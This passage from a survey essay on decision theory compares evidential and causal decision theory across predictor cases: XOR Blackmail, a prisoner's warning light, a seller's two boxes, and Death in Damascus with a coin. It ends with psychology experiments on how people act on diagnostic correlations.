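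The argument for refusing doesn't depend on this point, which an evidentialist will find hard to accept because she can see the letter. A causal decision theorist takes full account of the letter, which may convince her that she has termites, but she still refuses because paying won't remove them. She rejects the step from "payers with letters have sound houses" to "I should pay". The correlation among people who get letters comes from how the predictor chooses whom to write to. In the whole population, payers and refusers have termites equally often.

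The evidentialist's other reply is that she would have committed herself in advance to refusing. Before the post comes, her policy is no evidence about termites, so EDT values paying at −$10,990 and refusing at −$10,000. She should be willing to spend up to $990 on a device that stops her from sending the money. Once she has the letter, she would give almost $999,000 to have the device switched off. The device must therefore have no off switch, because otherwise the predictor will foresee that she would use it.

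The agent changes her mind because she reads the letter, not because the predictor has made his forecast. Suppose he has already made it, and his letter may be on her doormat, but she hasn't looked yet. Her choice of policy is still no evidence about termites, so under EDT she should still bind herself to refusing. Once she has read the letter, she should pay, according to EDT.

The online essay *Naturalized induction*, which is about a different problem for both EDT and CDT, remarks in passing that EDT recommends changing at once into an agent that sticks to the best policy whatever it later learns. So a follower of EDT who planned ahead would lose nothing to this predictor. But this is little help to a householder who first hears of the scheme from the letter. It also implies that people do better here if they have made themselves unable to take EDT's later advice. Eva, who lost money on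 the box with the cheque or the invoice, would have done better that way too.

MIRI's exchange includes a simpler case in which an EDT agent loses money because of what it is told about itself. The agent may take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of hitting the agent and making it do the opposite of what it otherwise would. If that happens, the agent must also pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. An EDT agent therefore values taking the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1, so the statement about it remains true. A CDT agent takes the $100, which makes the statement false. Soares concludes that someone can control an EDT agent by telling it facts about itself.

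The cosmic-ray story is weaker evidence against EDT than the letter is. The statement about the ray is true of the agent only because the agent believes it. An agent that doubted it would take the $100, and its doubt would be correct. The householder can't make the letter false by doubting it, because the predictor's rule makes his statement true whether she pays or refuses. She can believe the letter and still has to decide whether that is a reason to pay.

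### John's warning light

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge that following EDT amounts to managing the news, but they prefer their own case because nobody in it has unusual powers of prediction. John, the prisoner with the warning light, only has to predict his own behavior. In each of two rounds, the light matches his captors' earlier coin toss with probability 0.9. If he sees red, which stands for torture, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. He won't remember the first round during the second.

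Imagine 2,000 such prisoners, half of whom the captors will torture. If none of them pays, the 1,000 who face torture see 900 red flashes in each round, and the 1,000 who will go free see 100 in each round. If they all pay, there are more red flashes in the second round:

| | Nobody pays | Everybody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red flashes seen by prisoners facing torture | 1,800 | 1,890 |
| Red flashes seen by prisoners who will go free | 200 | 290 |
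| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Prisoners facing torture | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Money spent | $0 | $2,180 |

Paying saves nobody, but it adds 180 red flashes, half of them seen by prisoners who will go free, so a red flash becomes a slightly less reliable sign of torture. If John treats his own flash as a random one from the table, he assigns torture a probability of 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. EDT then recommends paying if he minds torture more than losing about $60.

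Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Even someone who follows EDT wouldn't pay the fee, since it doesn't change the risk of a migraine. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she paid the fee last year. John can't tell whether he is in the first round or the second, and he always makes the same choice on seeing red. By paying now, he gets evidence that he may have paid already, in which case the red light means little.

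### Not knowing which round it is

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result does not hold on the view that John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. Of the 2,000 prisoners, 1,180 see red at least once, and 990 of these face torture. Whether the prisoners pay changes neither figure, because the rigging affects only those who have already seen red. John's confidence that he faces torture is then about 0.84 either way, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

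Most philosophers who work on such questions reject this view, and Isaacs and Levinstein mention one reason. If each green flash were replaced with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, John would be certain to see both colours. On this view, he would then learn nothing about the coin from the lights, however reliable they were.

They also change the case so that it no longer matters which view of this kind of uncertainty is right. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John now never has the same experience twice, and all the main views agree on how he should reason. If he sees a dim red light, his confidence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does, so EDT recommends paying. Anyone who objects to the memory loss can replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure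 to make the same choices.

Some people respond to EDT's strange advice in such cases by rejecting either EDT or the usual ways of updating on evidence about where or when one is. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends keeping both. It is hard to blame the updating in the version with bright and dim lights, since John's uncertainty there is no stranger than being unsure what time it is.

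Isaacs and Levinstein also turn the question "Why ain'cha rich?" against EDT. The captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and payers also lose a dollar or two, so everyone can see in advance that paying does worse on average. An evidentialist could answer, as Ahmed and Price did about Mary, that John should compare himself only with people who have the same evidence. In the version with two brightnesses, payers even do better in that comparison. Of 2,000 prisoners who don't pay, 1,000 see a dim red light, and 900 of these face torture. Of 2,000 who do pay, 1,090 see a dim red light, and 945 of these face torture. But the percentage facing torture is lower among the payers who see a dim light only because 90 more prisoners have joined that group, half of whom will go free.

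The tickle defence doesn't help John, because the correlation depends on what he does when he sees red, and he can't remove it by examining his desires. Some versions of EDT permit an act only if it still looks best to someone who is certain he will do it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that such a rule would plausibly stop John from paying, but they point out that it sometimes forbids every option.

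They distinguish John from an agent who pays to avoid learning something that would lead to a worse choice later. In a version of Newcomb's problem, experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player gives them $1. She knows that if she learns the contents, she will take both boxes under EDT, and a good predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. Under EDT she should therefore pay the $1. Her payment at least protects her from a later choice that she now thinks is bad, whereas John has no later choice that matters and gets only a less informative light for his dollar.

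### Whether this is hiding from the truth

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", referring to the bird's supposed habit of hiding its head from danger. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed accepts that the theory recommends some options that signal good news without causing it, and others that "scramble their own signals of bad news", but he finds both defensible. John's dollar is a good example of the second kind.

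Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed answers the ostrich charge by distinguishing several senses of "ostrich-like". In some senses every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. He prefers to reserve the word for a theory that recommends manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because someone deciding whether to take it uses her current beliefs, on which her house is equally likely to have termites either way. The householder who pays isn't fooling herself in this way, because if the predictor is perfect, everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house.

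This clears EDT of recommending self-deception. But Isaacs and Levinstein, who agree with Ahmed about pills, object that John spends money to change what the light shows him and is no safer for it, and that objection doesn't depend on the word "ostrich". Ahmed's broader defence is that a person's choices are as open to outside influence as her digestion, so she shouldn't treat them as coming from outside the world she is trying to predict. That may be a reason to take a correlation seriously when a gene or a past state of the brain influences both the choice and the outcome. But it gives John no reason to pay, because the coin didn't influence his decision. His choice is evidence about the toss only because it affects how often he sees red.

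## Two boxes sold to a predictable buyer

John and the householder lost money by acting on a correlation, but a causal decision theorist can also lose money by refusing to act on such correlations. Newcomb's problem doesn't show this very well, because a two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) therefore describes an offer that a causal decision theorist accepts at a loss.

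In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller forecast what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, so if she expected him to buy neither, both boxes are full. Both of them believe that her forecast is right with probability 0.75 whichever choice he makes. He has no coin or other device whose result she can't foresee. After paying for a box, he gains or loses:

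| | Forecast box 1 | Forecast box 2 | Forecast neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### A loss that looks like a profit

Suppose he buys box 1. The seller foresaw this with probability 0.75 and left the box empty, so Pr($3 in box 1 | buys box 1) is 0.25. His average result is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25, and the same goes for box 2. Buying neither box costs nothing, so EDT recommends that.

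For CDT, let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before he takes his own choice into account, that she forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1, and:

Pr($3 in box 1) = p₂ + p₀

Pr($3 in box 2) = p₁ + p₀

These sum to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, whatever he believes about the forecast, so he buys a box.

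Once the buyer has paid, he shares the seller's estimate of the box's value. His purchase is evidence that she predicted it, so he now thinks the box is 75 percent likely to be empty and its contents are worth 75 cents on average. If she sells to 1,000 such buyers, she can expect to take in $1,000 and pay out $750.

FDT also recommends buying neither box if the seller's forecast depends on the buyer's decision procedure. If the seller instead goes by something like eye colour, and the buyer doesn't know his own, an FDT agent buys a box, as a CDT agent would. He also loses money if the 75 percent figure holds for people like him.

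### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and the theories disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller made her forecast on Sunday and will bring the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to bring them if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

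On Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, though he may not know which one. He can't make Tuesday's choice yet, so under CDT he predicts its result as he would predict the result of anyone else's choice, and he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 instead is better by five cents, so he pays. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

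Philosophers call a set of deals like this a *Dutch book*. Each deal looks acceptable to the person making it, but together they guarantee a loss. Some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected value rely on Dutch books, so it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to dismiss them only in this case.

Wells's Eva, who followed EDT, paid $2,000 to avoid seeing a light because she knew what she would do once she saw it. The buyer likewise expects on Monday to make a certain choice on Tuesday. Even someone who follows EDT on Monday should pay the 20 cents if he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the problem is Tuesday's purchase, not the decision to avoid it.

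A defender of CDT can point out that a theory's advice often changes over time for good reasons. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, but she takes both afterwards because she can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. The householder who follows EDT also changes her mind, because she has read the letter. The buyer, however, learns nothing and loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made the forecast before Monday. The advice she gets changes only because CDT evaluates a present choice differently from a future one.

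### Whether anyone could predict him

The seller doesn't need to predict very well for the scheme to work. This weakens what would be the most complete defence of CDT, that nobody can predict its followers well enough to run it. Suppose she correctly predicts which box the buyer will take only 60 percent of the time, and puts $2.20 in the other one instead of $3. CDT values at least one box at 0.5 × 2.20 − 1 = $0.10 or more, but the buyer loses an average of 1 − 0.4 × 2.20 = $0.12 per purchase. If she is right with probability 1/2 + e, the scheme works with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e).

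People are also bad at being unpredictable, even when it would help them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. Over a reported 2.2 million rounds, it won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly, however it reasons.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT and argues that some choices are much harder to predict than others. He thinks a real predictor could do well enough in the ordinary Newcomb problem by sorting people into groups that tend to choose differently. But he doubts that this would work in a problem of Ahmed's where the player also bets on whether the predictor was right. There, on one natural way of applying CDT, each option looks worse as soon as the player leans towards it. Neal imagines her with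 a button that switches her choice and a hidden timer that makes the choice final when it runs out. She keeps pressing the button, and her final choice depends on things like an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner. Even to be right 80 percent of the time, a predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail.

The buyer's preferences shift in the same way, so this argument should also apply to him if he really deliberates like that. Most people would get tired and settle on something. A buyer who gives up and takes the box on the left is easy to predict, and the rock-paper-scissors record suggests that many people are like him.

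If the seller does simulate the buyer, the buyer may wonder whether he is the simulation. Neal shows that this doubt lets a follower of CDT settle on a sensible strategy in Ahmed's problem, but it doesn't help with the two boxes. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be the real buyer or the simulated one, cares only about the real buyer's money, and expects his counterpart to buy neither box. If he is real, both boxes are full and buying one gains $2. If he is the simulation, the real buyer will buy nothing and gain nothing, whatever the simulation does. Buying a box is therefore worth $1 on average and declining is worth nothing, so he can't settle on declining.

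### Choosing at random

Tossing a coin would be simpler for the buyer. If the seller can't foresee how it lands, the buyer gets a full box at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average.

CDT never requires him to toss the coin, though. The value of tossing it is halfway between the values of the two boxes, so it can't be higher than both. If he thinks one box is more likely to be full, he should take that one. If he is indifferent, he may toss the coin, but he may instead habitually take box 1, and the seller can exploit that.

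In another version of the offer, the seller watches the buyer and removes all the money if she sees him choosing at random. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, and CDT takes that effect into account, so he won't toss one. He buys a box without randomizing and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why noticing a coin toss, or even someone muttering "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", should be less realistic than predicting a choice.

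One could also say that CDT isn't meant for such situations, so doing badly in them doesn't count against it. This reply is awkward for a two-boxer, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what is distinctive about CDT. In practice, though, nobody has much reason to stage Newcomb's problem, since it costs the organiser a million dollars whenever someone takes one box as forecast, whereas anyone who can predict followers of CDT can make money by selling them the two boxes.

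### Choices that still look right once made

Some versions of CDT permit only *ratifiable* options, those that still look best to someone who is certain of choosing them. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but none of the buyer's three options is. If he is certain that he will buy box 1, then box 2 is at least 75 percent likely to be full, and buying it has an expected gain of at least 0.75 × 3 − 1 = $1.25. If he is certain that he will buy neither, then each box is at least 75 percent likely to be full, and buying either one has an expected gain of at least $1.25.

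Schwarz defends a version of this kind in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's "orthodox CDT" evaluates options by what the buyer believed before deliberating, whereas a choice should have the highest expected value at the time the buyer makes it. No option does, so the buyer should remain undecided, and something other than his reasoning will then settle what he does. If the seller can't foresee what that will be, the buyer makes a profit on average, as he would with the coin. He has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday, and he does better than someone who follows EDT and buys nothing.

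Even indecision is unstable if she can foresee it. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying neither box is better than buying one, and if so the problem disappears. But he can also understand the view that no option here is rationally permitted or forbidden. In that case, a buyer who for some reason expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday. Schwarz doesn't find this very troubling, since a person may sensibly pay to prevent his own mistake, and this mistake is not permitted by CDT.

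This is a good answer to the objection that CDT approves every step towards a certain loss, but it is less useful to a predictable buyer deciding what to do on Tuesday. The obvious reason to buy neither box is that people who buy one lose money on average. That average depends on the probability that a box is empty given that it is bought, which CDT does not use, so Schwarz would need a different reason for buying neither.

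The answer also doesn't cover a case of Gallow's that Schwarz discusses in the same post and finds more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices and filled the boxes accordingly:

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that she ends up with A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
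| Forecast that she ends up with B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| Forecast that she ends up with C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor foresaw that she would keep it, A is worth nothing, and swapping costs her $60 and gets her $100, so she gains $40. If he foresaw that she would swap, A holds a $100 debt and B holds nothing, so paying $60 to swap again leaves her $40 better off than keeping A. Under CDT she therefore pays, and she still prefers to swap once she is certain that she will. But if the predictor is never wrong, everyone who swaps loses $60, and everyone who keeps the first box breaks even.

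Schwarz replies that the set-up is unfair to followers of CDT. The predictor puts a debt in the first box a CDT follower takes but leaves that box empty for a follower of EDT, so the CDT follower has worse options when offered the swap. Two-boxers likewise say that one-boxers end up richer because they were given better options. Anyone who accepts that excuse in Newcomb's problem should probably accept it here, though whoever sells the swaps still collects $60 each time.

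### Policies and pessimism

Another way to change CDT is to have it evaluate whole policies. Judged before Monday, "refuse to pay, then buy neither box" is 20 cents better than "pay", so a buyer who sticks to the best policy never pays. But if the seller just turns up with the boxes, the buyer has only one choice to make, and he still buys a box and loses money on average.

It is also hard to say where a policy should begin. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have wanted before her first decision, she should take one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the scan. If she had no decision to make about a peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she should take both boxes. Or suppose the buyer's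 wife, who shares his bank account and follows the same decision theory, receives Monday's offer instead of him. She would pay the 20 cents, and it is unclear whose policy should prevent this.

Oesterheld and Conitzer view more favorably a buyer who has no single probability for what is in the boxes. He considers several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each purchase by the one that makes it look worst. He therefore buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both, since that is better by $1,000 on every probability. Borchert, who works on decision rules for such imprecise beliefs, also thinks these rules are relevant to this offer. The drawback is that the buyer is pessimistic in other cases too. If the seller had filled one box without forecasting anything, and the buyer had no idea which, he might refuse for the same reason,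 though either box would seem a good buy at $1.

*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* changes the causal graph instead. It describes a similar trap for agents who think of causes as physical processes ordered in time. An agent escapes the trap by drawing the graph's arrows according to what constrains the sources of variation in a system. This resembles Price's proposal about the meaning of "cause".

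### Death in Damascus

In Ahmed's case, a traveller can pay for a coin. The case builds on one that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, which also gave *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. As in the case with Mount Olympus, Death has already perfectly forecast where the traveller will be tomorrow, and he tells her he will meet her there. She is in Damascus and can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000.

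If she is 90 percent confident that she will stay, she should be equally confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, fleeing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = $899 and staying is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = $100. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she should become more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. The two options are tied when she is 50.05 percent confident that she will stay. On Joyce's version of CDT she may then do either, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT then determines only what she should believe, not what she should do.

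She dies whichever city she chooses. EDT and FDT recommend staying, since that at least saves the dollar the journey costs. A follower of CDT sometimes pays for the journey, and Levinstein and Soares think it is little comfort to her that she would have lived if she had stayed.

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

In Ahmed's version, which Levinstein and Soares call *Random Coin*, the journey to Aleppo is free. A man offers to sell the traveller a coin for $1. If she buys it, the toss will send her to one city or the other with equal probability. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin, but not how it lands. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts perfectly where she goes.

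| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 |
| Stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buys the coin | $499 | $499 |

The last row gives averages over the toss. Let p be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT:

Goes to Aleppo: 1,000p

Stays in Damascus: 1,000(1 − p)

Buys the coin: 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

The first two values add up to $1,000, so one of them is always at least $500. CDT therefore never recommends buying the coin, even for a cent. Under EDT, the coin is also worth $499, but each city is worth nothing, because Death will be there if she chooses it herself. EDT recommends buying the coin at any price below $500. FDT gives the same recommendation, since Death's forecast depends on her procedure but how the coin lands does not.

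By choosing whether to buy the coin, she decides whether Death's forecast of her whereabouts stays accurate. She ends up where he foresaw if she doesn't buy it, but buying it makes her destination depend on something he couldn't foresee, so she escapes half the time. She has no control over how the coin lands, and buying it doesn't move Death.

This makes the coin a better purchase than the householder's payment to the letter-writer. If 1,000 travellers choose a city for themselves, all of them die, and if they all buy the coin, about 500 live. A policy of paying for letters left the number of infested houses unchanged. The coin would help even if we hold Death's location fixed, as CDT requires. Any traveller who chose Aleppo and met Death there would have had an even chance of survival if she had bought the coin and he had still been in Aleppo.

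A causal decision theorist will correctly answer that she would have done even better by staying in Damascus, which would have saved her for certain and for free. This is why CDT ranks one of the cities above the coin. But she can't use this fact to save herself, because if she had been going to change her mind and stay, Death would have foreseen that too.

The coin is not a dominated option either. In each column one city is better than the coin, but the other is far worse. Someone can therefore buy the coin, or refuse the seller's two boxes, and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is better whatever the opaque box holds.

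### Defences of choosing a city

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that Death could have the powers the story gives him. If he relies on the traveller's past habits, they may be little help in predicting what she does just after meeting him. If he simulates her deliberation, he will reach the point where the two cities are tied and get no further, because whatever breaks the tie is not part of her reasoning. This objection is fair if Death models only her reasons, but it fails if he simulates her whole brain, including whatever breaks ties, or if the traveller is a deterministic program.

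Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements up to the last moment, the gadget is clearly worth using. In the second version, the goalkeeper picks a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget would be pointless here, and that Random Coin is like this second version. But if the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots with his eyes closed, even against players who change their minds, the kicker scores once in a hundred times without the gadget and half the time with it. The gadget seems pointless mainly because it is hard to believe that such a goalkeeper could exist, and that was Lu's first objection.

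Much depends on what exactly Death can foresee. *Dicing with death*, another of Schwarz's posts, separates four possibilities. Suppose that a follower of CDT stays undecided between the cities until something breaks the tie. With the values used here, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
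| Only how indecision ends | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, so Ahmed's example depends on the third, where Death can predict how the traveller would break a tie in her head but not how a coin she tosses would land. That assumption isn't absurd if the coin is truly random and her brain isn't.

The post denies that CDT recommends staying undecided, even in the third row. Someone who knows that Death foresees how her indecision will end expects to die, so every definite option looks better to her than staying undecided. But if she becomes certain that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better by a dollar. No choice and no state of indecision is stable. To make this easier to accept, the post replaces the dollar with the loss of both arms. A traveller who is sure she will buy the coin has no reason to think that Death is in Aleppo rather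 than Damascus, so she may ask why she doesn't just go to Aleppo and keep her arms. Her reason not to is that if she were the kind of person who gives in to this thought, Death would probably have foreseen it.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025), a more recent defence, begins with a similar case that has a safe option instead of a coin. An envelope holds $40, and two boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other, and if he forecast the envelope, he put $50 in each. CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more, although people who take a box usually find it empty. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, think the rational choice is the envelope. They use counterexamples to reject the principle of never choosing a causally dominated option, but they still recommend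 two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, on other grounds.

Solomon argues that a causal decision theorist can agree if she is averse to risk. She might, for example, weight each possible improvement on the worst result by the square of its probability. If she gives the envelope forecast a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25, a box is worth $31.25 to her instead of $50, and she takes the envelope. Risk aversion works less well for Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes. A buyer with the same aversion to risk who thinks each box is 50 percent likely to be full values it at 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −$0.25 and declines. But once he is certain he will decline, each box is at least 75 percent likely to be full, and he values it at 3 × 0.5625 − 1 = $0.69 or more.

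Caution is no reason to prefer the coin either, because the coin is as risky as the cities. Solomon therefore defends indifference between them in a version of the case where the coin is free. A traveller who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city gives herself an even chance of surviving in Aleppo. That chance is the average of certain death if Death is there and certain survival if he isn't. The coin gives her an even chance of surviving wherever Death is, so it is as likely to make her situation worse as better.

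The coin makes her situation worse only if she would otherwise have avoided Death, and by the rules of the story, nobody who chooses a city without the coin avoids him. Solomon's argument uses the probabilities that CDT requires, so it explains why a causal decision theorist would be indifferent but gives someone who doubts CDT no new reason to agree.

*Dicing with death* concedes more at the end. It suggests that when no option is stable, a causal decision theorist could compare the options by what she would expect from each if she had settled on it. Under this rule she would buy the coin, and the buyer would decline both boxes. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is stable there. But the rule would need a restriction. In the case with Mount Olympus, none of the three destinations is stable, and the rule would send her up the mountain even though that option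 is dominated.

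## People told that tolerating cold water is a sign of health

The buyers and travellers in these cases follow a decision theory exactly. Most people have never heard of one, and psychologists have studied what they do when they are told that an act is correlated with a state it doesn't cause. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known experiment of this kind.

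Their 38 subjects were undergraduates who thought they had joined a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics", a cover story quoted in *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The students each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand, exercised hard, then put the arm back in the water. Before the second test, the researchers falsely told them that there were two types of heart, and that people with a Type 1 heart were likely to be ill more often and die younger than people with a Type 2 heart. The researchers also made up a link to cold tolerance, telling half of the students that people with Type 2 hearts tolerate cold better after exercise and the other half that they tolerate it worse.

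Most students shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Those told that a healthy heart increases tolerance tended to keep their arm in the cold water longer than before, while those told that it decreases tolerance tended to take their arm out sooner. Neither change could have affected what type of heart they had.

The researchers then asked whether the students had changed their times on purpose. Only nine said they had. Of the 29 who denied it, about 60 percent thought they had the healthier heart, compared with two of the nine, or about 20 percent. One different answer among the nine would have moved that second figure by 11 points.

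### Whether the students were following EDT

Only half of these students could be described as everyday followers of EDT who put up with pain in return for good news, since the others got their good news by leaving the cold water early.

A bigger difficulty is that the correlation was supposedly found in people who weren't trying to get a particular result. A student who endures the cold because of the story about hearts is like Knab's reluctant drinker, whose drinking was no sign of a high IQ. As in the tickle defence, if she knows why she is holding on, her time in the water is little evidence about her heart, and EDT gives her no reason to suffer. Most of the nine students who admitted trying seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since few of them thought they had the good heart.

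Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying had deceived themselves. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, counts their work among the studies that model self-deception on deceiving another person, and he rejects that model. The model is puzzling because one person would have to know the truth and also be deceived about it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, take the comparison with deceiving someone else more seriously. In their model, one mental process selects acts and another draws conclusions from them, much as an onlooker would. A person who keeps her arm in the water is then sending a signal to herself. The signal can reassure her only if the second process has no access to the first's reason for choosing the act, whereas the tickle defence assumes that she knows that reason.

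Another possibility is that a student who assumed he was healthy, and heard that healthy people last longer, simply expected the water to bother him less. His denial would then have been honest.

### Voting to bring out other voters

In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked people to imagine an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old graduate-student notes, the election had two parties with four million supporters each, and four million independents. Some respondents read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents were evenly split, so the party that got more of its supporters to vote would win. Respondents in the second group were more likely to say they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters of their party.

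One ballot adds one vote in either election, but in the second, a supporter who votes may take her own vote as a sign that people like her are voting too. Suppose that voting raises her estimate of her own party's turnout by one percentage point, but not her estimate of the other party's. She then expects 40,000 more votes for her side. EDT counts all of them as a reason to vote, unless she already knew how keen she was to vote, while CDT counts only her own.

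The voting study comes closer than the cold-water study to what EDT recommends, because other voters may be deciding for the same reasons as the voter herself. It is weaker evidence about behaviour. According to the notes, the respondents only answered a questionnaire about an imaginary country, and people who say they would vote often stay at home.

### A computer program as the predictor

Eldar Shafir and Tversky gave people Newcomb's problem itself in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants in an earlier experiment might have imagined that their choice retroactively affected the prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent this by telling people that the predictor was a computer program, actually fictitious, that based its forecasts on an existing database. Of 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) still took one box.

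Shafir and Tversky thought that taking one box is justified only if the choice causes the prediction. They explained the result by *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, although they wouldn't say they believe they can. They saw a similar failure to think through the possibilities in the prisoner's dilemma. Many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether that was to defect or cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

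EDT recommends that pattern to someone who expects the other player to reason as she does, even though it looks confused. While she doesn't know what he has done, her cooperating is evidence that he has cooperated. Once she knows, her choice is no longer evidence about his, and she should defect. So the pattern doesn't show that people were thinking magically. Taking one box doesn't show it either, because a participant might accept something like EDT or FDT, or might not quite believe the story. Counting all 26 one-boxers as quasi-magical thinkers assumes that two-boxing is right.

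Later experiments also make a general belief in magical influence seem less likely. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the *illusion of control*, the supposed tendency to feel luckier when choosing for oneself, for example by picking one's own lottery numbers. They expected a robust effect but found that choosing rarely made people think a good outcome was more likely, unless it really was. Most of the exceptions were people who had thought all along that the options differed. This removes one of the more natural comparisons for Shafir and Tversky's claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, which was about how people act and not about what they would say they believe.

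### When people know where a correlation comes from

People behave differently when someone explains the correlation to them. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants learned that an act went with a good result, and the researchers varied the explanation. Participants tended to choose the act if they were told it caused the result. They were much less interested in it if they were told a third factor caused both, although the statistics were the same.

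Most people in Cheryl's position, then, would probably eat the banana once they heard about the potassium deficiency. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, attribute this to people thinking of a choice as an intervention. In Hagmayer and Sloman's other two experiments, participants treated choices and outside interventions alike.

In 2010 Saito and Shimazaki tested this further with cases where one cause has two effects. They asked participants to estimate probabilities after a deliberate choice, after an intervention and after an observation. Estimates for choices again resembled those for interventions. But they didn't reflect how common the cause was, although under CDT they should have. If Cheryl had the deficiency on 60 percent of days instead of 20, her chance of a migraine after an intervention would be 0.58 instead of 0.26. The participants seem to have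 understood which arrows to delete without doing the rest of the calculation.

Self-deception may explain why the students in the cold water acted on a correlation that they couldn't have believed was causal. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can fool themselves in this way only if it is unclear whether they are doing something or just observing it. They had participants track dots on a screen as quickly as they could, and told some that speed was a sign of high intelligence and others that it was a sign of low intelligence. Participants shifted their speed towards the flattering result only when the feedback was vague.

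Nobody can say exactly when a person can no longer bear cold water, so a student can keep her arm in for another ten seconds and regard that as a measurement of what her body can take. Someone deciding whether to eat a banana can't easily pretend that she is only observing herself, not making a choice.

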